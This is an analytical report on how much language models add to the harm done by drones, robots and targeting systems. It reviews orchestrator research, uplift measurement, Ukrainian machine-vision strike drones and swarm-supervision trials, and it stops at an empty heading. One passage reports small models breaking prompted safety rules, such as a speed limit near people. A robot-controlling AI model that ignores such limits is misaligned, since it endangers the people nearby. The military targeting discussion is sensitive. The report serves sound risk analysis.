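# How much harm language models add when they direct existing drones, robots and targeting systems

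## What does it mean for a language model to direct narrow systems?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. Since about 2023, robotics researchers have also used these models to turn a person's typed or spoken sentence into commands that a drone or robot then carries out. Armed forces want the same capability, and the US Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for it.

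Most of what a machine does after it receives an order does not depend on a language model. Drones can already hover, fly a mapped route and follow a car, and cameras can already pick out people and vehicles. If someone uses such a machine to do harm and gives the orders through a language model, the model may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing. How much it contributes is a separate question from how dangerous a model would be if it reasoned and acted on its own.

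A harmless example helps distinguish the two. Someone at the edge of a car park tells an inspection drone to find and photograph a white van.

### One order, layer by layer

The task uses three layers of machinery, which together make up a stack. Perception is sensing and recognising. Here, a camera supplies pictures and a detector marks which parts of them are vehicles. Targeting is choosing and locating an object or person, in this case the one white van among eleven vehicles, which is ahead and to the left. Actuation is moving or releasing something. Here, a flight controller runs the motors that carry the drone across the car park and keeps it steady in gusts. Each part of the stack is a narrow system, meaning software or a machine that does one kind of task. The detector, for example, can mark every van in a picture but cannot fly the drone.

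Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, built a small working version of this at Yale, using a cheap off-the-shelf drone in an office, with a chair in place of the van. The drone streams video to a nearby computer, where an object detector called YOLOv8 produces a list of object names and positions. A program combines that list with the user's order ("Go and take a picture of the chair") and a description of the drone's functions, then sends the text to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. GPT-4 returns a plan seven tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The nearby computer reads the plan and calls the functions in turn, so GPT-4 neither receives images nor controls the motors. On average, the drone began to move 1.2 seconds after the order and finished in just under eight seconds. All ten runs succeeded, though the chair was in plain sight at the start.

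A ready-made function of this kind is called a primitive. Some of TypeFly's primitives are simple, such as moving forward, turning clockwise or checking whether a named object is visible. Others combine several steps, such as "scan", which turns the drone in eight steps of 45 degrees and checks for the object at each one. The language model selects primitives, puts them in order and supplies their inputs, such as the word "chair" or "van". A program that turns a person's order into instructions for one or more narrow systems is called an orchestrator.

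The orchestrator does a job that hand-written rules did in older robots. *Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design, in which a task-planning layer sets goals, a behaviour-control layer sequences actions and an execution layer communicates with the hardware. Engineers wrote the rules for moving from one task to the next by hand, and had to rewrite them for a request like "avoid birds and inspect roof cracks". The language model takes over that hand-written part, to a degree that varies between systems. In *CoDrone* (2025), the model returns the name of a flight function and its input values. The model does even less in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025). When a user asks to check all forests within 5 km of Purdue University, it fills in a form with four fields: starting point, target, range and number of aircraft. Conventional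 algorithms then work out the routes and the take-off and landing patterns, and a human pilot approves each stage.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly, without an orchestrator. Because the same network interprets the instruction and controls the movement, it is much harder to tell what the language part has added.

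### Directing a machine and building one

A language model provides live direction when it works while the machine is operating, as it does in all the systems with an orchestrator. It provides engineering help when somebody uses it beforehand to write, connect or repair the software that the machine will run. Suppose a technician has a detector and a drone that aren't connected, and asks a chatbot for a program to link them. Once the program works, the drone can find white vans without a language model.

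Misuse is easier to stop when a model directs drones live than when it helps someone program them. A company that runs a model can cut off a user who is directing drones through it, and the drones then receive no more orders. But cutting off a technician who has already finished a program with the model's help doesn't stop the program from working. Much of the evidence concerns engineering help but gets cited as if it concerned live direction. A study in which a chatbot helps students program a robot isn't evidence about whether anyone should let a chatbot command one.

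Some research uses language models both to help with engineering and to direct machines live. For *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), researchers in Troyes had ChatGPT generate pairs of plain-language orders and matching drone code. They used these pairs and some code by human developers to train CodeT5, a far smaller model, which then directed simulated drones by translating orders into code. The result also suggests that translation alone does not require one of the most capable models, at least in a simulator. In *CaP-X* (2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues go further and have the model replace the human engineer. The model writes a program for a robot arm, the arm runs it, and the model reads the error messages and writes a better one. Success at this task is evidence about the model's ability to program at least as much as about its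 ability to direct a robot.

### What "without general reasoning" assumes

General reasoning here means working out a course of action in a situation the designers did not provide for, including revising the plan when it fails. To study the link by itself, we assume that the model lacks this ability and can only turn an order into calls to existing functions. If the white van has left the car park, such a model returns "not found" rather than inferring that the van is probably at the loading bay and looking there.

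Yuan and colleagues' system comes close to this assumption, and its gaps show what the assumption leaves out. Telling the system that "this is an urgent medicine delivery" changes nothing, because the form has no field for urgency. They place it at the bottom of a five-level scale that runs from "LLM-as-Parser" to "LLM-as-Autopilot", with the model doing more of the planning at each level. Reasoning can even interfere with a narrow enough job. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes instructing models to suppress step-by-step reasoning and answer only with "Move" or "Turn" commands. A DeepSeek model kept producing reasoning, which made its commands invalid.

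In practice the distinction soon becomes unclear. Plain speech leaves things out, and filling them in takes some common sense. One of TypeFly's tasks, for example, was to find something "yellow and sweet" on a table that held a banana and a lemon. TypeFly also has a function called "probe", which asks the model a short question mid-flight, and another called "replan", which stops the drone and requests a new plan based on the current view. Chen and colleagues tested "replan" with an apple behind a chair. The drone reached the apple in seven runs out of ten with replanning and in none without it. The drone and its flying skills were the same in both cases, so the difference came from being able to ask the model again. Most people would call what the model then did a modest piece of reasoning.

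So the assumption describes a restriction that a designer can impose by keeping the list of functions short and forbidding second attempts. A person who means harm has no reason to impose it. The assumption is still useful for estimating how much harm the link would add if the model could only translate.

### Five routes to added harm

A language model could increase the harm from existing machines by lowering the skill needed to build or operate them, letting one person direct more of them, speeding up decisions, or planning independently. Only independent planning requires general reasoning.

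Developers most often promise that language models will make systems easier to operate. Research on ordinary software partly supports this. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, most of which predate today's models. It reports that conversational interfaces take less effort to learn than graphical ones but do not beat them on every kind of task, and that their appeal can fade as users learn the graphical interface. For drones, Wang and colleagues showed 20 people clips of the same tasks flown from a conventional ground station and through their language-model system. The viewers preferred the language model in 55 of 100 choices. They all had professional backgrounds in drones or robots and did not fly the drones themselves, so the result is very weak evidence of how easy a beginner would find the system.

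Helping to build a machine is engineering work that uses the language model's ability to program, but the finished machine does not need to reason about anything.

A person's span of control is the number of machines they can direct at once. In a demonstration by Yuan and colleagues, a pilot adds "I have 5 UAVs for the mission", and five drones each receive a sector of forest. The model changes a 1 to a 5 in the form, and a conventional routing program divides up the forest. The larger span of control is not clearly a gain from language, because the pilot could have entered the number in a box on a screen just as well.

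Using a language model can make narrow systems faster or slower to direct. Typing a sentence may be quicker than setting a dozen waypoints by hand, but the model takes a second or so to answer. That is too slow for keeping a moving van in the middle of the picture, and narrow systems do that part without the model. Letting the model write free-form code also adds delay. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, identifies such code as a bottleneck, and TypeFly's restricted language cut the wait by up to 62 per cent compared with Python, a general-purpose language.

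In independent planning, a person states a goal and the model decides where to look, what to do when the first idea fails and when to give up. A person still has to make all of those decisions on the other four routes.

### Measuring what the model adds

Uplift is what a person can do with the model minus what the same person could do with the best tools available without it. Those tools, and the results people get with them, are the baseline. The idea is close to "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which is the risk from a model compared with the risk that already exists. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio to a difference. They divide performance with the model by performance without it, U = HAI/H, so a value of 1 means no change. If a person could not do the task at all before, H is zero and U is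 infinite, which they treat as an alarm. This helps to spot new abilities, but it is misleading for estimating harm because a rise from no successes to one in a thousand also counts as infinite, while the difference is only one in a thousand.

Organizations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another.

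The baseline for comparison also changes over time. OpenAI judges help with biological and chemical threats against the "tools available in 2021", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Fixing a date is useful because search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with ordinary internet access may also be getting help from a model, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out. But if the date is too early, the comparison attributes to the model everything that has improved since, including drones. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, add that the right comparison depends on the threat. They distinguish between whether a system can do something at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. The ten photographs of the chair are evidence on the first question.

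For machines that take orders, comparing four conditions isolates the harm that the language model adds. The person, the drone and the car park are the same in all four.

| Condition | What the person uses | The van order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Existing controls | Fly by joystick or map, watch the video, press the shutter |
| B | A fixed menu offering the same functions as C | Select "van", "white" and "photograph", then press start |
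| C | A language model confined to those functions | Type the order; the model selects the functions |
| D | A language model free to write code and replan | Type the order; the model may also write a new search routine, or change the plan if a lorry blocks the view |

C minus B is the effect of language direction, and D minus C is the effect of reasoning. The whole gain over existing controls breaks down as

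D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

People tend to forget B − A, the gain from packaging detection, search and flight into functions that anyone can call. This gain needs no language model. Someone who compares a drone directed by a language model with one flown by joystick measures B − A and C − B together and is likely to credit the model with both. Robotics research has the same problem. Fu and colleagues complain that elaborate primitives make it hard to tell a model's ability from its designers' preparation, and success fell across the 12 models they tested as those primitives were taken away. D therefore has to keep all the functions of C and add freedom to them, because otherwise a poor result might reflect only the missing functions.

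Condition B is rare in the literature. *Towards A Natural Language Interface for Flexible Multi-Agent Task Assignment* (2023) proposes almost exactly the right experiment, in which one group gives constraints in words, another chooses them from a drop-down menu, and a scheduler runs without human oversight as the control. More often, researchers compare the language model with a weaker alternative. Yuan and colleagues tested their models against keyword matching and similar rules on a public set of everyday service dialogues. The best of the rules extracted 41 per cent of the values correctly, the smallest language model 70 per cent and the largest 87 per cent. These results don't show how much a language model adds over a menu, because a person who picks "white" and "van" from a list gives an unambiguous order with no sentence to interpret.

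## How does a spoken or typed order become a machine's movement?

Engineers connect a language model to a machine in four main ways. The model can choose from a list of skills, write a short program, send structured calls to the machine's own interface, or form part of a vision-language-action model that outputs the movements itself. These designs differ in how much they leave to the language model and how much somebody has to build before the first order. A spoken order usually has to be converted to text first, and the system then handles it like a typed one. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to convert spoken commands for a humanoid robot.

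### Choosing from a list of skills

Language models can give sensible advice that a robot cannot follow. Asked for help with a spilled drink, one may suggest a vacuum cleaner when the room has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that avoided this by having the model choose from a fixed list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table", instead of writing its own steps. SayCan ran on a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen and used Google's PaLM as its language model. A language model can assign a probability to any text as the continuation of another, so the researchers gave PaLM the order and the opening of a numbered plan, then read off how probable each skill was as the next step.

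These probabilities take no account of what is in front of the robot. Each skill therefore has a second number, the estimated probability that it will succeed in the current state. This estimate comes from a value function, a separate neural network that the team trained by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty stretch of floor. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

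score of a skill = P(the skill is useful for the order) × P(the skill succeeds in the current state)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score. The system then adds that skill to the plan as a completed step and scores the whole list again, repeating until the word "done" scores highest. Multiplying the numbers makes sense if, as Ahn and colleagues assume, a failed skill makes no progress toward completing the order.

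Suppose the inspection drone has three skills, and the white van is behind it when the order arrives. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Useful for the order | Succeeds now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the white van | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Turn until a white van is in view | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Return to the launch point | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The drone would photograph empty tarmac if it used only the language model's numbers. The success estimate moves the photograph from first place to last, so the drone turns round instead. Returning to the launch point is the easiest thing the drone could do, but it ranks below turning round because it has little to do with the order. Once the van is in view, the success estimate for the photograph might rise to 0.95, which would bring its score to 0.57, and the drone would take the picture.

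In the kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of 101 orders, and for 67 per cent when the researchers removed the success estimates. The difference was largest for orders that depended on the robot's starting position, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan chose correctly for 64 per cent of these orders with the estimates and 18 per cent without them. PaLM dates from 2022, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. On long orders, most failures occurred because the language model chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

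The language model decides which skill comes next and when to stop, but it can't improve a skill or add one to the list. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, the plans for 21 drawer orders were all correct, but the robot completed only a third of the orders because it kept mishandling the drawers. When the robot moved from a mock kitchen to a real one, the share of orders it completed fell by 14 percentage points, while the share planned correctly fell by only three.

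Most of the work went into the skills. The team defined 551 of them, and operators with virtual-reality controllers steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. The language model needed no extra training. If there were only three skills, a person could do the model's part by pressing one of three buttons, which is the fixed menu of condition B. Finding the right button among 551 takes longer, so typing a sentence starts to save effort.

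### Writing a short program

An order such as "keep turning right until you see the van" is hard to express using a list of skills, unless somebody has already made a skill that links turning to seeing. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write that link itself, in a few lines of Python code. They used Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model released before ChatGPT.

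The method needs a prompt with two parts. Hints tell the model which functions exist, and examples pair an order with the code that carries it out. The new order goes at the end as a comment, and the model continues the text with code. For the van, the result might look like this:

```
# find the white van and photograph it
for step in range(8):
    vans = find_objects("white van")
    if vans:
        centre_camera_on(vans[0])
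        take_photo()
        break
    turn(45)
```

Engineers wrote the four functions that find, centre, photograph and turn, and the language model supplied the sequence, the loop, the condition, and the numbers 8 and 45. Before running such a program, Liang and colleagues' software checks that it doesn't import other code or try to run text as code, then gives it access only to the functions provided. If no white van appears in a full circle, this program ends because it has no instructions for what to do next.

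Writing code also lets the model turn vague words into numbers. For example, the model wrote a shift of ten centimetres when told to move a drinks can "a bit to the right", and doubled the speed when told to do something again "but faster". If a program calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model to write it. New functions must still ultimately rely on existing ones, so the model can combine a drone's abilities but can't give it a sensor it lacks.

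Liang and colleagues report that a program can refer only to what the perception functions can describe and can use only the movements that somebody has provided. In 2022, none of the perception functions could detect whether a path was "bumpy". The system also treated every order as feasible and had no way to check in advance whether a program would work.

Before a language model can write programs for a robot, people must supply a detector, a set of movement functions and some examples, but they don't have to collect demonstrations for each task. Liang and colleagues compared such a program-writing system with CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulated task of arranging blocks and bowls. On familiar orders that required spatial precision, CLIPort succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the program-writing system 89 per cent. On unfamiliar ones, CLIPort almost never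 succeeded, while the program-writing system succeeded 62 per cent of the time. So the language model helped with new orders, but CLIPort would have been slightly better for repeating the same task every day.

Newer versions still leave the details of movement to other software. Even when Fu and colleagues give the model only basic functions, its program calls a motion planner or similar solver, which can check for collisions and work out how the arm can reach a point. One call can run the robot's controller through many updates. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, describes the connection to the physical world as the central bottleneck for this approach, because code consists of discrete symbols while real movement is continuous and uncertain. For example, if the code tells the drone to turn 45 degrees in a gust, it may turn only 40.

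Some designers restrict the program further. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, describes a system called Code-BT that converts generated programs into behaviour trees, branching structures of conditions and actions that robot engineers used before language models.

Program-writing has features of both live direction and engineering help. The model writes the van program while the drone waits, which looks like live direction, but the user can save the program and run it again later without the model. This design can also reach condition D, because the model can invent a search routine that no engineer put on a menu.

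### Sending structured calls

A structured call is a short message in a fixed format that names one function and fills in its inputs, such as "go to vehicle 7". The machine carries out the call and reports back, then the language model produces the next one. The inputs aren't limited to a prepared list, as SayCan's skills are, so nobody has to prepare a separate skill for every object. The model also commits to only one step at a time, rather than writing a whole program, and can use each result to choose the next step.

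For the van, the model might first call a function that lists the vehicles in view. The detector returns eleven entries with colours and positions. The model picks the white one, number 7, and calls the function for flying to a vehicle. The drone's own software works out the route and returns "arrived". The model then calls the camera function. If the drone had returned "path blocked", the model would have received that message before making its next call. SayCan had no such report, and a failed skill affected the next choice only if the success estimates changed.

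The same arrangement works for different machines. A ground robot at the car park would have a function for driving, and a camera at the gate would have one for zooming. The model needs a description of each machine's functions, but not of how a drone's motors differ from a robot's wheels.

Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer IPA research institute in Stuttgart, connected a language model to a humanoid robot through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing functions to such models. The robot's movement functions include walking, grasping and gesturing, each with an input for speed. Other functions return the distance to the nearest person, the battery level and the recent commands. The model responds to a command with a mix of spoken replies and function calls.

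The researchers tried four language models with the same set of functions. Three ran on their developers' servers, and the fourth, a small open-weight model called qwen3:8b, ran on a single consumer graphics card. If one company cuts off a user, the user can connect another model to the same machine and functions. The replacement may be worse at choosing which functions to use, but it does not have to learn how to walk or fly because the functions already handle those movements.

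In this design the model decides which function to call, with what values, and when the job is finished. It can only do what the interface has functions for, and it can't exceed a limit that the machine enforces. A rule written into the prompt is much weaker. Bajrami and colleagues gave the models five safety rules in a prompt, including one to keep the robot below 30 per cent of its top speed when a person was within a metre. In tests with scripted commands and made-up sensor readings, GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, broke the rules up to 13 times in a session of 100 commands, while small models from Anthropic and Google almost never broke them. A speed limiter in the robot's software would have enforced the speed rule every time, whichever model was connected.

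Each machine first needs an interface with a clear description of every function. Building it can be a small job if the manufacturer already lets programmers control the machine, but a large one otherwise.

### Turning pictures and words directly into movement

A vision-language-action model turns an order into movement without a list, program or call in between. Watts and Cui, in *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), credit two earlier models, RT-2 (2023) and PaLM-E, with showing that what a network learns from pictures and text on the web can carry over to controlling a robot. The leading vision-language-action models now include Physical Intelligence's π models and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

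*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Some four billion of them come from Gemma 3, a Google model that takes images and text. Most of the rest are in an "action expert", a smaller network that turns the larger one's internal activity into movements. The model takes in recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and produces an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements for the arms or hands. The robot often carries out only the first part of the chunk before the model takes in new images and predicts the next one.

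The training data are recordings of robots at work, mostly with people steering them. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded movements become more probable, given what the cameras showed and what the instruction was. In symbols, it maximises the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded chunk of movements, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the instruction with any other labels. π stands for the model, which is where the name comes from in robotics. Recordings of clumsy and skilful attempts would normally average out into something mediocre. Ai and colleagues therefore label each one for speed, quality and mistakes, so that a user can later ask for fast, good work.

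If a model like this were trained for the inspection drone, it would take the camera picture and the words "photograph the white van" and output movements that bring the van into the frame. A person would have no numbered list of eleven vehicles to check before the drone moved. A researcher also couldn't replace the language part with a menu, so conditions B and C would be very hard to compare.

Such a model can influence everything down to individual movements, but only within the range of its training. For example, training it to fold laundry with two arms does not enable it to fly a drone. Its grasp of language can also be much narrower than a chatbot's. Watts and Cui found that π0.5, an earlier version, turned on a simulated stove every time it was told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

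Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through step by step. The company then trained a separate planning model on those spoken steps, and this model took over from the person. A person could already supply the missing instructions by talking, so the planning model only removed the need for someone to be there.

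People must first collect demonstrations for each new robot, although far fewer than before. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version of Google DeepMind's model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This figure isn't directly comparable with SayCan's 68,000, because the new model starts from a great deal of earlier robot data, but it does show how many examples a new user now has to collect. Google DeepMind has since released a newer version, introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) as its most capable model of this type.

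Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) similarly offers the company's latest models to outside developers. The developers upload demonstrations, train the model further, test it on their robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One start-up spent four days on this process to get a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of small parts. Another customer uses a model to run a wheel loader that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. In most of these cases the model runs on a remote server, so the company could in principle cut off a customer. It has less control over its first model, π0, because it released the model's parameters for download in February 2025.

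### Slow planners above fast controllers

The newest systems combine the designs. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 alongside its vision-language-action model. ER 2 can take in text, images, video and audio but, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, outputs only text, so it can't move a joint itself. Parada says ER 2 takes the order, monitors the room, works out the steps and passes them to the vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. ER 2 then tracks progress and corrects a step that fails. In π0.7, a planning model similarly turns "clean the kitchen" into smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door".

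To photograph the van, a planner might output "find the white van", "move closer" and "take the picture". Software on the drone would turn each step into a path or a series of movements, and the flight controller would adjust the motors to carry them out.

The layers exist mostly because a language model is too slow to control motors directly. TypeFly's drone took 1.2 seconds to start moving after an order. Bajrami and colleagues allow half a second for a message to reach a language model on a remote server and for the answer to return. A small drone stays upright only because its flight controller keeps correcting the motors. A reasonable round figure is 400 corrections a second, or 480 in 1.2 seconds. A drone that had to wait for a language model to make each correction would crash before the first answer arrived.

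Grasping has the same problem. An object that slips out of a robot's hand falls more than a metre in half a second, so sending a message to a remote server and waiting for a reply takes too long to help catch it. The correction has to come from a system close to the hand that reacts in a small fraction of that time.

Delay also affects which instructions are worth sending. If the white van is driving at five metres a second, it covers six metres while TypeFly's model is producing an answer. An instruction to fly to the van's position would send the drone to where the van used to be, but an instruction to keep the van in the picture would still be correct, because the tracker on the drone updates the position with each new image. A slow planner is therefore useful only if somebody has already built functions that keep running between its messages. The difficult part here is following the van,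 and the tracker does that in the same way when a person starts it by tapping the van on a screen.

Vision-language-action models are faster than planners of this kind, but they also need a way to keep the robot moving during delays, such as having it carry out one chunk of movements while the model computes the next. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a method for keeping large models of this type precise and fast despite long delays. Google DeepMind's on-device version runs without a network.

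Quicker language models will shorten the pauses between steps, but engineers will still have little reason to put one in charge of balance, since a cheap controller already does that job without a network connection. Any uplift from a better model is therefore more likely to come from better decisions about what the drone does next, or how it recovers when the van has gone, than from steadier flight.

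Layers also make it harder to stop misuse by cutting off the model. When the connection drops, the drone finishes its current skill, the tracker keeps following the van, or the program runs to its last line. SayCan's design leaves at most one short action to finish, while a program with a long loop could keep running for the rest of the flight.

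## What could these machines already do without a language model?

Drones and targeting software would do some harm even if nobody had invented language models, and that harm doesn't count as uplift. The baseline covers everything that worked before chatbots became popular in late 2022, as well as newer machines that don't use a language model. These include the self-guiding drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, whose software recognises objects in images and steers towards them but doesn't take orders in words.

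### Drones that fly the last stretch themselves

Most small explosive drones in Ukraine have depended on a pilot who watches live video and steers by hand. Jamming or a hill can block the video, and moving targets are hard to hit. Newer drones carry a small computer with machine vision. The pilot chooses a target, and the software then tracks it and flies the rest of the way, even if the radio link fails. Litnarovych, citing a Forces News report from May 2026, says the software flies the final several hundred metres.

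Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, collected hit rates in 2025 by interviewing Ukrainian officials and drone companies. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, around 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed with manual flying and around 70 to 80 per cent with machine vision. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. However, the figures are estimates, some from people who sell machine-vision software, and do not come from a trial that compared the same pilots with and without it.

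The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Bondar also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, and described it as a fall from earlier rates. If each attempt has the same chance of success, then

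average number of drones per hit = 1 / (share of drones that hit)

An average pilot, with a hit rate of 15 per cent, needs nearly seven drones per hit. A skilled pilot, at 40 per cent, needs two and a half. With the software, the hit rate is 75 per cent and a hit takes about 1.3 drones. The software therefore improves an average pilot's results fivefold but doesn't quite double a skilled pilot's, so much of its benefit comes from making up for lack of skill. Bondar's training figures fit this. Soldiers used to need many hours of flying practice, but they can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

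Newer hit rates are scarce and no better sourced. DroneXL (2026) gives a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but the number comes from a sales pamphlet. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That count omits misses and combines drones with and without machine vision, so it can't give a hit rate for either.

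The number of these drones has grown quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted machine guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025. The article calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. If half the drones became four times as likely to hit and the fleet stayed the same size, there would be 2.5 times as many hits (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4).

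Drones have also overcome some early limits. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described longer-range drones with machine guidance that had been striking Russian supply convoys since the spring. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that Russian developers had started serial production of a drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it.

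In Bondar's account a person still chooses what to hit, but machines can also do this without a language model. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. A 2021 United Nations report started an earlier story of this kind, about a military quadcopter in Libya, but did not establish that the drone had acted on its own or killed anyone. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield nevertheless states, in a book extract in Literary Hub, that the drone hunted down a person automatically.

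### One person supervising a swarm

From 2017 to 2021 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more robots, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. One of its teams tested whether a single person could supervise a swarm. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the results from the last field exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

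The supervisor, or "swarm commander", wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To search the outside of a building, the commander pointed at it and picked "Surveil" from a menu. A program called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles nearby and sent them instructions. Each drone or ground robot then planned its own route around obstacles, and a drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one. The team also wrote longer mission plans in advance, and the commander could start a whole phase with one press.

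This is condition B, the fixed menu, on a large scale. One person could send out dozens of machines within seconds without anyone giving an order to a language model.

Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the results are weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. The researchers collected data in 12 shifts. Rain forced the first four into a hotel conference room, where the commanders directed only simulated vehicles. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

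Only 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3 per cent, showed overload. The share was higher, at 16 per cent, in the first 35 minutes on the day when important visitors came to watch and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the communication network kept failing.

The workload scores have a serious gap. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers took the visual part of the score from an existing model of a person supervising one large drone. The commanders had to watch many things at once, which was probably the most demanding part of their job.

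The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying. On the main days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles ready. On the visitors' day, 74 real vehicles set out in the first 35 minutes, and the number of different vehicles the commander had used passed 100 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The team laid out 140 real vehicles for the final shift, but two commanders shared them.

Most of the trouble came from the machines and the network. Vehicles that launched together blocked each other's paths. Older drones crashed on a day with gusts of 28 miles an hour. When the network slowed, the positions on the commander's map lagged by half a minute or more, and one commander said, "We were flying blind." A language model would not have fixed any of these problems. It might have helped with another complaint, that selecting individual vehicles by hand was tedious and led to mistakes.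 But commanders had to do that only when they couldn't rely on the dispatcher to choose vehicles, so a better dispatcher would have helped too.

The exercise made perception easy because printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians, and the vehicles only had to read a code. The commander also had a lot of human help. Other team members swapped batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones that had been knocked out in the scenario. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account from another part of OFFSET, lists five human roles around a swarm, with a separate operator steering it instead of the swarm commander. Adams said in a statement quoted by The Engineer that she was not presenting the work as "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

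There is good evidence that a trained person with a graphical interface can direct dozens of robots at once when the robots handle their own movement. Adding a few more robots may not affect the person's performance much. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people monitored simulated swarms, and small changes in swarm size barely affected their performance but did affect how hard the task felt.

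Designers of these interfaces borrowed from strategy games, in which one player commands dozens of units. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) describe an Android app they built in 2014 and modeled on StarCraft II. The user tapped drones on a map to select them, then tapped a destination or a button such as "land" or "hover". The app could not detect when a drone had crashed, and it shifted each drone's endpoint at random to keep drones with the same destination from colliding. Other designs let the user direct machines without selecting them. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), also part of OFFSET, a person marks areas on a touchscreen and the robots spread out to cover them.

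Armies at war have been slower to adopt one-to-many control than these demonstrations might suggest. Krishnan and Ting report that front-line units flying for long periods usually still need one operator for each drone, because flying and watching several at once is too much work. There is room to increase the number of drones per operator, but a language model wouldn't necessarily do that, since the OFFSET commanders could control many vehicles mainly because the vehicles navigated by themselves. Krishnan and Ting now propose to add a language model to their old app, but they have no results yet.

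### Software that recommends targets

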